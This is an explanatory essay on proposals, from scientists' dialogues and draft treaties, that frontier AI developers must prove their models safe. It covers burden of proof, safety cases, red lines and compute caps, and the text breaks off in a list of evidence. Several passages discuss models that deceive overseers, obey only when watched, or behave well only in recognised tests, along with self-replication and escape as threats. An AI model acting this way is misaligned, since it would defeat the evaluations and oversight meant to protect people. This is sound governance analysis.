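# Proposals requiring AI developers to demonstrate safety under international agreements

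## The duty to demonstrate safety: who must show what, and how convincingly

The duty to demonstrate safety is a proposed rule that would bar the companies and institutes building the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models from training or releasing a model until they had shown that doing so was safe enough. Versions of the rule have come from scientists' dialogues, draft treaties and, more recently, some developers, several of them as part of an international agreement. No treaty in force imposes it. Some authors instead use the term "affirmative safety". In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues use it for a developer's positive case that its work keeps certain risks below limits that a regulator has chosen.

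The proposals apply to frontier developers, the small group of companies and institutes that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time, known as frontier models. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023 but is not one now. Since nobody can measure a model's capability before it exists, treaty proposals often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as the trigger for their requirements. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes 10²⁶ operations for the hypothetical model on which it tries out its method.

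A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm if someone misused the model or it escaped human control, such as the ability to guide a person with no scientific training through making a deadly pathogen. A red line is an outcome or behaviour that an agreement forbids for every AI system, such as substantial help with a biological weapon. An early-warning threshold is a capability level below the red line at which developers must give stronger proof of safety. A state might set one at the point where a model can correct a biology student's laboratory mistakes as well as an experienced technician can. Usage varies. Buhl and colleagues use "capability red lines" for the levels that their hypothetical model must stay below, which are closer to thresholds than to forbidden outcomes.

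### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The phrase "proving safety" combines two questions that lawyers treat separately. The burden of proof determines which side must present evidence and which side loses if that evidence is insufficient, while the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. In English-speaking countries, the accuser normally carries the burden in both civil and criminal courts, but a civil claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

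Suppose a developer wants to release a model and a regulator worries that it could help people make pathogens. They agree on a test in which volunteers without training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one, half of them with the model's help. The volunteers who use the model do slightly better, but the groups are small and the difference could be due to chance. Whether the developer can release the model then depends on who bears the burden of proof. It can if the law requires the regulator to show danger, but not if the law requires the developer to show safety.

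The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is higher. Suppose the law requires 95 per cent confidence from whichever side carries the burden, and let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the model is dangerous. A regulator with the burden can block the model only if *p* is at least 0.95, while a developer with the burden can release it only if *p* is at most 0.05. For any value in between, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on which side carries the burden. If the standard were only "more likely than not", the burden would matter only when *p* was exactly 0.5.

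### Three regimes

Most goods sold in Europe are allowed until shown dangerous. According to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, consumers and their associations must in most cases demonstrate the danger of a product on the market. It lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions, which are forbidden until shown safe. Buhl and colleagues point to a similar rule in nuclear power, petrochemical plants and rail, where a regulator must approve the operator's argument for safety before granting a licence. A duty to demonstrate safety would likewise require developers of frontier models to show that their models are safe.

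Under an outright ban, evidence of safety makes no difference. The EU's AI Act prohibits social scoring, for example, even if a company can show that its own scoring system harms nobody. The Act has milder rules for other AI. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, AI for uses such as medical diagnosis must be tested before it reaches the EU market, while developers of general-purpose models must document their technology for regulators and publish summaries of their training data. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

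A ban can work together with a duty to demonstrate safety. The ban, or red line, forbids an outcome whatever the evidence, and the duty requires the developer to show, before it acts, that its model will not produce that outcome. Without the duty, a state could enforce the red line only after someone had found a model that crossed it.

Wasil and colleagues justify placing the burden of proof on developers by pointing to established practice in high-risk industries with mature risk management, where the manufacturer has to show that risks stay below an acceptable level. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of states' obligations to regulate AI, adds an argument about information. It draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent when the International Court of Justice refused in 1995 to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear tests. Weeramantry reasoned that where damage may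 be irreversible, the party that creates the threat may hold most of the information about it and should therefore provide the proof.

That argument is weaker for AI than for bombs. Buhl and colleagues agree that developers have better information than regulators, but they also describe frontier systems as novel, complex and not mechanistically understood. A developer may know more than anyone else about its model and still not know enough to prove it safe. This is no reason to return the burden to regulators, who know less, but governments should know that placing it on developers could act as a ban until the science needed to prove safety exists.

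A general commitment to caution does not settle the matter either, so supporters of the duty to demonstrate safety need reasons specific to frontier AI. The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a risk before science has confirmed it, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found that most experts do not read it as calling for bans or a reversed burden of proof. According to EUR-Lex, when the EU acts on the principle it may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but it must examine each case and cannot extend the requirement to all products.

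### Three claims a developer might have to prove

A developer would usually present its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or company board decides. In Buhl and colleagues' method, the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

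A safety case requires more than compliance with a list of rules. Running every required test shows that a developer followed a procedure, but Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about the outcome. This approach also makes the developer, rather than the regulator, responsible for working out which precautions are good enough. The drawback is that reviewing a safety case depends on judgement, so a bad case may get through, whereas outsiders can easily check compliance with specific rules.

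What a safety case must show depends on its claim. The simplest claim is that the model lacks the dangerous capability, and a safety case based on it is called an inability argument. The strength of this argument depends on elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or further training to get the model's best performance, because a low score may reflect too little effort by the testers. A rule-out is a developer's or evaluator's finding that a model has not reached a given capability threshold. Buhl and colleagues stress that even with a sound rule-out, the developer must also justify the threshold and explain why a model below it is safe enough to release.

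Once a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has to claim that its safeguards work. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict who can use it, or monitor what users do. In an example by Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The evidence has to cover what determined people can get out of the model when they try to defeat these safeguards. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues judged existing systems highly vulnerable to such attacks.

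When the concern is what a model itself might do, its outward behaviour may be poor evidence of safety. Wasil and colleagues imagine two models that give identical answers in testing. One follows its developer's instructions, and the other has learned to follow them only when it infers that someone is watching. A developer could tell them apart only with evidence about their internal workings, and methods for obtaining it were immature when Wasil and colleagues wrote.

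California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm, and to take "reasonable care" to put appropriate safeguards in place. It would have placed the duty on developers but held them to a modest standard, since reasonable care requires much less than proof that nothing will go wrong.

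The most ambitious claim is that total risk lies below a set level. Wasil and colleagues would have regulators set a limit for each category of harm. Their illustrative limits are one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control over AI systems, and one in 1,000 for an economic shock. Their table does not give the period these probabilities cover, which a law would have to specify. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million per year. US nuclear regulators ask reactor designers to show that the expected frequency of core damage is less than once in 10,000 years, a figure that Wasil and colleagues cite as a model.

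One claim can support another. In the example by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep total risk below a limit, and the argument for having met it is that the model lacks the capabilities that could cause the harm. But a claim about total risk is much harder to establish than a finding about one ability, because it has to cover every route to the harm, including routes nobody has thought of.

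A numerical limit also differs from a standard of proof, though the two are easily confused. The limit sets how much risk is tolerable, while the standard sets how sure the regulator must be that the developer has kept within it. Suppose a developer argues that its model carries a one-in-a-million risk from biological weapons, and a reviewer is 99 per cent sure that the argument is sound. Suppose also that the true risk would be one in a hundred if the argument were wrong. The reviewer's 1 per cent doubt alone then contributes a risk of one in 10,000, which is ten times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest. With limits this low, the chance that the argument is wrong can contribute more risk than the argument itself estimates.

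### Two errors, and who pays for them

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake: blocking a safe model or approving a dangerous one. If it blocks a safe model, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and people who would have benefited from the model go without, usually without knowing it. The harm from a dangerous model, such as an epidemic or a cyberattack, may reach people in many countries, including some whose governments had no part in the decision. The developer would compensate them only to the extent that a court could force it to.

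For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard makes a harmful model less likely to pass and a harmless one more likely to be blocked. Better evidence can reduce both errors. How strict to be depends on how harmful each error would be. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the harm from passing a dangerous model and *B* the harm from blocking a safe one. Release is worthwhile only if *p* × *L* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means that *p* must be smaller than *B* / (*B* + *L*). If a wrong release would be a thousand times as harmful as a wrong refusal, *p* has to be below about one in a thousand, and it makes sense to demand strong proof from the developer. If the two errors are equally harmful, the cut-off is one half and the case for reversing the burden of proof mostly disappears. Much of the disagreement over the duty is about this ratio, and Buhl and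 colleagues report that experts disagree significantly about how large the risks are.

### From treaty to developer

The harm can cross borders, and a national rule protects a country only from the developers it governs. This is the main reason for wanting an international agreement, but treaties bind states, not private companies. Each state that accepted the duty would therefore have to impose it on developers through a statute that forbids the step, names the authority that judges the evidence, sets the standard and provides penalties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a more centralised arrangement, in which developers submit safety cases to an international body that approves or rejects them. Re-running part of the computation would then show whether the training matched the stated plan, and international inspectors could review the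 code if that check required more access. Even under this arrangement, a state would have to compel developers to submit their safety cases.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law shows how treaty obligations can reach companies through a party's own laws. Its first article requires each party to adopt or maintain legislative, administrative or other measures that give effect to it (Council of the EU, 2024). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database, in its entry *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, records the EU's declaration that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so a company in Europe would encounter the treaty's requirements as EU regulation.

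The convention does not yet fully bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which relied on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. States that have only signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but they do not yet have to comply with it fully.

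The convention's entry into force would not create a duty to demonstrate safety either. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) states that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. Hoxtell, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Negotiations on military AI have produced no such duty. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years, but no binding rules (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

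Frontier developers already show some of their safety evidence to governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how they work with private evaluators and report to AI safety institutes, public bodies that several states have set up to test advanced models. Much of that reporting is voluntary, and a developer that stopped would not violate any treaty.

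## What the scientists' dialogues have asked for

Since 2023, a group of scientists from China and Western countries has urged governments to require this kind of evidence. The group meets at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and each of its five meetings has produced a joint statement. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The statements are not binding, but they show what scientists from rival states could agree to ask of developers, and those requests changed from meeting to meeting.

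### Ditchley Park: satisfying the regulator

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, contains the statement in English and Chinese. The signatories wanted governments to define clear red lines, though they did not list any. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Before deployment, and also during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

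The two language versions differ on how binding this would be. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will stay within the red lines. The Chinese version uses "must" and adds that the purpose is to obtain the regulators' approval. A government could follow the English text and still let a developer proceed without satisfying the regulator. The Chinese text describes a licence that the developer would need to proceed. The Chinese verb, *zhengming*, can mean "demonstrate" or "prove", so it does not by itself imply a stricter kind of evidence.

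In the press release, two of the founders went further than the group's statement. Bengio called on developers to demonstrate the safety of their approach before training as well as before deployment, and Russell added that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The joint statement contains no such prohibition, and its duty to demonstrate safety begins only once training is under way. The timing matters because a model can be stolen or misused inside the company before release, but a developer that has not started training has no model to test.

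The signatories also wanted developers to give the authorities their predictions of how their systems would behave in outside evaluations and after release. Correctly predicting what independent testers will find is some evidence that a developer understands its model, whereas a good test score could be luck. Other recommendations included compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, independent audits, and a commitment by leading developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety.

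### Beijing: five red lines and three kinds of evidence

The scientists filled in the red lines in March 2024, when they met in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, which the signatories described as a list to build on:

- **Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help.
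- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its capability or likelihood of crossing the other lines.

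The wording determines what a developer would have to show. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do. On a literal reading, a developer could not satisfy the cyberattack line by training its model to refuse, because the model may still be able to attack a bank. The developer would have to show that the model lacks the ability, or restrict what it can reach. The weapons line concerns the effect on people. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen but its safeguards reliably keep that information from users, nobody's ability has increased, so evidence about the safeguards could be enough. The power-seeking line concerns what a system does, so a developer would have to show how the model acts in situations that no tester has set up.

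Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" also need definitions before anyone can test against them. To measure a substantial increase in someone's ability to design a weapon, an evaluator needs a point of comparison. A model might help a great deal compared with a textbook but hardly at all compared with a rival model already on the market. If regulators used the rival as the comparison, each new model could pass as long as it was only slightly more dangerous than the last. The Beijing signatories recognised part of this problem and called for methods to make the red lines testable before any system came close to crossing them.

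The IDAIS scientists placed the "onus" on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the lines, and gave rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of how to do so. These methods differ greatly in strength. An empirical evaluation tests how a model behaves in a sample of situations. A quantitative guarantee puts an upper limit on the probability of a bad outcome. A mathematical proof shows that the outcome cannot occur if certain assumptions about the system and its surroundings hold.

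The signatories introduced these examples with "such as" and joined them with "or", so a developer could claim to have met the demand with tests alone. Only the word "convincingly" sets a standard, and the signatories did not specify whom the developer has to convince.

The deception line makes reliance on tests harder to defend, because an evaluator who tests a model for the other four dangers assumes that the model is not hiding what it can do. A developer would therefore have to address deception before anyone could put much trust in its results on weapons or cyberattacks, and running more tests of the same kind would not be enough to do that.

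### From the onus to the safety case

In May 2024, Bengio, Yao, Zhang and other participants made the argument to a wider scientific audience in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024). Their co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the economist Daniel Kahneman. They rejected the idea that powerful new systems should count as safe until proven unsafe, because testers can easily miss problems. They wanted developers to carry the burden of proving that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and they pointed to aviation and medical devices, where companies already make safety cases.

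A developer that has to keep risk within an acceptable limit may leave some chance of disaster, provided that it is small enough, but one that has to show that its system "will not" cross a red line may, read literally, leave none. Some scientists both co-wrote the *Science* paper and signed the Beijing statement, and the two groups probably had the same kind of rule in mind, but copying the two wordings into law would produce different laws.

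The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, produced the most detailed version of the duty. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) states that frontier developers "must demonstrate" to their own country's authorities that no model they train or release will breach limits like the five from Beijing. The English text from Ditchley had used "should", and the Beijing sentence that put the onus on developers had not specified who would receive their evidence.

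The Venice signatories proposed only limited testing for models below an early-warning threshold. They considered testing insufficient for more capable models because it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding". Developers of these models would have to submit a high-confidence safety case, which the signatories described as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case would also have to cover the developer's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable.

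This is narrower than the usual meaning of a safety case, which need not be quantitative. The signatories presented it as common practice in safety-critical engineering. An engineer estimating how often a pump fails can draw on years of records from similar pumps, but a frontier developer has no comparable record for a new model. It is unclear whether anyone could currently write such a case. The signatories begin their statement by acknowledging that the science needed to control and safeguard advanced AI does not yet exist.

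The division between the two groups also has a weakness, because a developer has to test a model to learn whether it has passed the early-warning threshold. If the tests underestimate the model, it falls into the group that needs only limited testing, and nobody asks for the stronger proof. The strict part of the framework thus depends on the same coarse tests that the signatories judged inadequate. Setting the thresholds far below the red lines would reduce this problem, since evaluators could underestimate a dangerous model somewhat and still catch it, but it would also put a larger number of harmless models through the full procedure.

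The IDAIS scientists were more cautious about timing. They would require the safety case before deployment. For models above the thresholds, they added only that states "could" have independent experts approve the case before further training or deployment. They also expected the duty to continue after release, with automated checks that would verify that the safety case's assumptions still held and shut the model down if someone operated it outside the conditions the case covered. For example, a developer that had argued that a chatbot was safe could not rely on the same case after connecting it to a power grid.

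### Shanghai: models that deceive

By the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists no longer treated deception as a future danger. According to the IDAIS organisers' summary, the signatories judged that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes the change from earlier statements, which had described the risks as largely in the future. The chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, signed the Shanghai statement.

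The signatories called for authorities to require safety assurance from developers, including rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after deployment. They also wanted global red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Finally, they asked for research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add safety to a finished model.

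The word "verifiable" is new here. The Beijing lines were prohibitions, and only two of them mentioned what a system does or causes. The organisers describe the Shanghai lines as limits on actions that AI must never take, and Concordia AI calls them behavioural. A system that copies itself to an outside server can leave a record for an inspector to examine, but it may have the ability to do so for months without using it. Limits on behaviour are therefore easier for one state to check in another than limits on ability, and an international agreement needs such checks.

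Verifiable lines are not necessarily easier for a developer to satisfy in advance, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The evidence of deception that led the signatories to want verifiable lines also makes good behaviour in an evaluation less convincing. Safety by design would help with this only if a developer could show that the design had worked, so the request for research addresses a need that the request for evaluations does not.

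### London: thresholds and delay

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026 and had a narrower subject, attacks by people who use AI. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, published the text in English and Chinese in its announcement *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected groups and individuals with very little capacity to have access to some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely.

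The London scientists reported that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They did not say whether any system had crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. If one had, the Ditchley statement would have called for shutting it down. The London scientists instead asked for access controls, such as identity checks on users, and for early access for trusted defenders, who could repair weaknesses before a wider release.

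They also wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds for cyberattacks. Reaching a threshold would trigger testing before deployment and a delayed release. A "legal compact" would make this binding, whereas developers now rely on voluntary commitments. "Legal compact" is the firmest legal language in the London text. The burden of proof no longer appears, and the English text that Tsinghua AIR published does not contain the words "onus", "safety case" or "red line".

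If developers must demonstrate safety, uncertain evidence keeps a model off the market. Under the London proposal, a model is delayed only once someone establishes that it has reached a threshold, so an uncertain result could let it through. The proposal also leaves unclear how anyone would know that a model had reached a threshold before running the tests that the threshold triggers. Cheap preliminary tests could solve this by identifying which models are close enough to need the full set, but the compact would have to provide for them.

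The delay also has a new purpose, which is to give governments and companies time to assess the risk and repair vulnerable systems. The signatories stressed that it need not be permanent. If a model can break into the software that runs a water supply, for example, the developer could release the same model with much less danger after a three-month delay in which the operators fix the software. The model's safety would then depend partly on conditions outside the laboratory, so a safety case written only about the model would be incomplete. When a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works, are released for anyone to download, the delay is the only chance to act, because the developer cannot recall the model afterward.

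To address biological misuse, the signatories proposed graded oversight modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Authorities would get early access to models that might give dangerous help, so that developers would not make the most important judgements alone. The signatories cited controlled studies in which AI helped substantially more with virology protocols than internet access alone. Internet access is therefore one possible baseline for the Beijing weapons line, which did not specify one.

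### Who signed

The founders took part in all five meetings, but the other signatories changed. None of the Ditchley signatories was listed as holding a post at a company that trains frontier models. The CHAI list includes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute.

The company leaders who joined in Beijing all came from Chinese firms. According to the IDAIS list, they included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of AI governance, also signed, and did so again in Venice and Shanghai. The organisers report that Chinese officials who heard the red lines proposal the next day were enthusiastic, but the organisers mention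 no commitment.

The Venice list was the first to include someone from a Western developer, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, also signed, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and digital industries authority. Bowman signed again in Shanghai, where the signatories also included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI. Two signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Concordia AI describes as important in China's safety evaluations, policy advice and standards.

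For London, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders among the signatories.

These names show that the demand for proof extends beyond Western academics and into the industry, but not that the companies accept it. A chief executive has more power to carry out a promise than a researcher does, but neither signature bound the firm, and the first four lists include nobody with a post at OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The dialogues also invite people who are already worried about extreme risks, so agreement among participants is a poor measure of what AI scientists generally think.

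### Appeals outside the dialogues

A larger group took up the red lines in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement. The campaign's website lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The call gives less detail about what developers must do, but people who disagree about safety cases or approval before training can still agree that some outcomes should be forbidden.

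Writing from a Chinese perspective, Dong Ting argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 article on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, that trust should rest on mechanisms that make deception harder and less worthwhile, since nobody can verify goodwill. Dong would have scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before deployment. They would also work out how independent checkers could work without seeing model weights or trade secrets.

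The mechanism does less than the title suggests. Making deception costly is a much lower standard than proving a system safe, and it addresses the honesty of claims at least as much as their correctness. A developer could report its tests truthfully and still be wrong about its model. Still, honest reporting between rival states would be an achievement. Dong also accepts that verification cannot remove politics from the technology, because people still have to choose where to set the red lines and where the test data come from.

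The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) concerns the research that any such evidence would need. Agreeing on research requires less of governments than licensing does. The document followed a scientific exchange that Singapore organised in May 2026 to encourage public and private investment in safety research. Contributors came from universities in China and Singapore, the technology company Huawei and Japan's AI Safety Institute, among others. They wrote that revenues from frontier models had grown by more than 400 per cent in a year, and they wanted safety research to keep pace.

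In October 2026 about 400 scientists signed a letter that asked for containment rather than proof of safety. To prove a model safe, a developer needs to know what it can do and how it will behave. Containment lets the developer concentrate on barriers, such as cutting the model off from the internet and limiting who can use it, even if its abilities are poorly understood. However, someone still has to show that the barriers will hold against a capable system. Containment also suits a model inside a laboratory better than one on sale to millions of people.

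Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, disagreed with the letter. He has argued for years that fears of AI escaping human control are exaggerated. For anyone who puts the probability of a catastrophe close to zero, the losses from delaying useful models outweigh the harm that either containment or proof would prevent. Evidence about the size of the risk might persuade such a critic, but rewording the duty would not.

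### Confidence, judges and failure

A legislator turning these statements into law would first have to define "convincingly" and "high-confidence" with a number, or at least a recognised legal standard. The choice has large effects when many developers rely on it. Suppose ten developers each submit two safety cases a year, and every case just meets the standard. If the standard is 95 per cent confidence, and that confidence is accurate, one unsound case is accepted each year on average. At 99.9 per cent, one is accepted every fifty years. An unsound case does not always lead to disaster, because the model may be harmless anyway, but the drafters of a treaty meant to prevent irreversible harm would need to choose between these figures.

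The dialogues also leave unclear who would judge whether a developer has demonstrated safety. The Ditchley signatories chose regulators. In Venice, the IDAIS scientists proposed that developers report to domestic authorities and that independent auditors check their claims. They suggested that independent experts might also approve the safety case. They also wrote that the analysis should be able to convince the scientific community, which has no procedure for reaching a verdict. The statement does not specify whose view would count if one country's authority accepted a safety case that foreign experts rejected. The signatories asked states to work towards recognising each other's frameworks, which presupposes that states trust each other's assessors.

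The least developed part of these proposals is what happens when a developer fails to prove safety. A test may show that the model is dangerous, or it may be inconclusive, as small trials often are. A rule that places the burden of proof on the developer blocks the release in both cases, but it would be strange to treat them the same way afterwards. If the model is shown to be dangerous, a state might want the developer to delete it or lock away its weights. If the test is inconclusive, the state might let the developer run a larger trial and apply again.

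The statements only partly cover what happens when a safety case fails. The Ditchley signatories called for shutdown once a system crosses a red line, which responds to proven danger rather than to missing proof of safety. The Venice option of requiring approval before further training implies that a developer without approval has to stop, but the signatories did not say for how long, or what should happen to a half-trained model. They were clearer about models already in use, which would shut down if they operated outside the conditions of their safety case. The London scientists envisioned a delay for models that reach a threshold and left its length to the compact. Under any of these proposals, a developer would need to know before it spent money on training whether a failed safety case meant another attempt, a long wait or the loss of the model.

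## What the draft treaties would require

The scientists' statements left open what would happen to a developer that could not prove its model safe. Anyone who drafts a treaty has to settle that, along with when the duty to prove safety starts and who judges the evidence. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have written several draft treaties and outlines for controlling advanced AI, none of which comes from a government. Some would let a developer with good enough evidence go ahead, while others would forbid the activity until states jointly lifted the ban, whatever evidence a single developer had.

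One of the earliest draft treaties is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote in 2023. Miotti heads ControlAI, a campaign group in London, and Wasil led the work on affirmative safety. The treaty's central provision is a cap on the training compute that anyone may use. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) explains how the cap would fit into a wider policy. Although dated 2025, the paper addresses governments preparing for Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023.

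*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed draft treaty. Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose staff expect a catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. It later appeared in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

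The other three proposals are outlines. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and others at ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for twenty years while states build institutions to control it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the shortest text, a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

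### Where the duty starts

The compute-cap treaty and MIRI's agreement both base their restrictions on training compute. Under the treaty's second article, developers may train models freely below 10²¹ operations and must satisfy national regulators between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. Above 10²⁴, nobody may develop, possess or use a model, for civilian or military purposes. The same article bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the compute used. MIRI's agreement, in Articles II and IV, sets its lower threshold at 10²² and has the same cap.

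That cap is far below the frontier. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. Another such model would be at least ten times over the limit, and its developer could not apply for permission, however good its evidence. Under both texts, developers would submit evidence only for models smaller than those at today's frontier, so nobody would review the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

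The drafts also differ on existing models. The compute-cap treaty forbids possession and use, so its literal wording would make it illegal to run GPT-4. MIRI's agreement would allow existing models to stay in use but limit further training of them to 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many with public weights. They concluded that states could not stop people from using those models but could stop anyone from altering them heavily.

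MIRI's lower threshold depends on how much hardware inspectors could realistically track. Article V would require every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could therefore do a small unreported run on undeclared hardware, but a forbidden run would take so long that few would try.

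Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, evidence of danger would trigger restrictions, rather than a quantity of compute. Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, described the proposal in *Time* in November 2024. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control, as judged by the public AI safety institutes. Until then, the burden of proof would lie with the institutes, and developers could continue training. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the 2025 review that develops the proposal, adds a compute threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits. The audits would help because an institute that can examine only the models it already suspects will probably examine them too late.

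ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* combines both approaches. It would ban superintelligence and some abilities that could lead to it, such as breaking out of a controlled environment or improving other AI systems at machine speed. Developers of other powerful systems would need licences, and compute would be one measure of how powerful a system is.

The superintelligence statement has no measurable trigger, so a developer could train a series of increasingly powerful models and maintain that none of them was superintelligent. The signatories do not ask it to prove this. MIRI's draft treaty closes that gap with a presumption. Under Article II, if a developer trains a model without authorisation and breaches the limits, states must assume that it was trying to create superintelligence. The developer cannot rebut the assumption afterwards, for example by showing that the model only forecasts the weather.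 It would have had to ask for an exemption beforehand.

### What a developer would have to show

Miotti sets the hardest test. A company training a model in the middle band would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low, and government inspectors would check its results. As examples of suitable evidence, he suggests that a company might show that it:

- understands how its model reaches conclusions
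- knows every fact the model has learned
- can prevent the model from ever producing certain content
- has a convincing case that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative
- has made the model's safeguards so strong that defeating them would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000.

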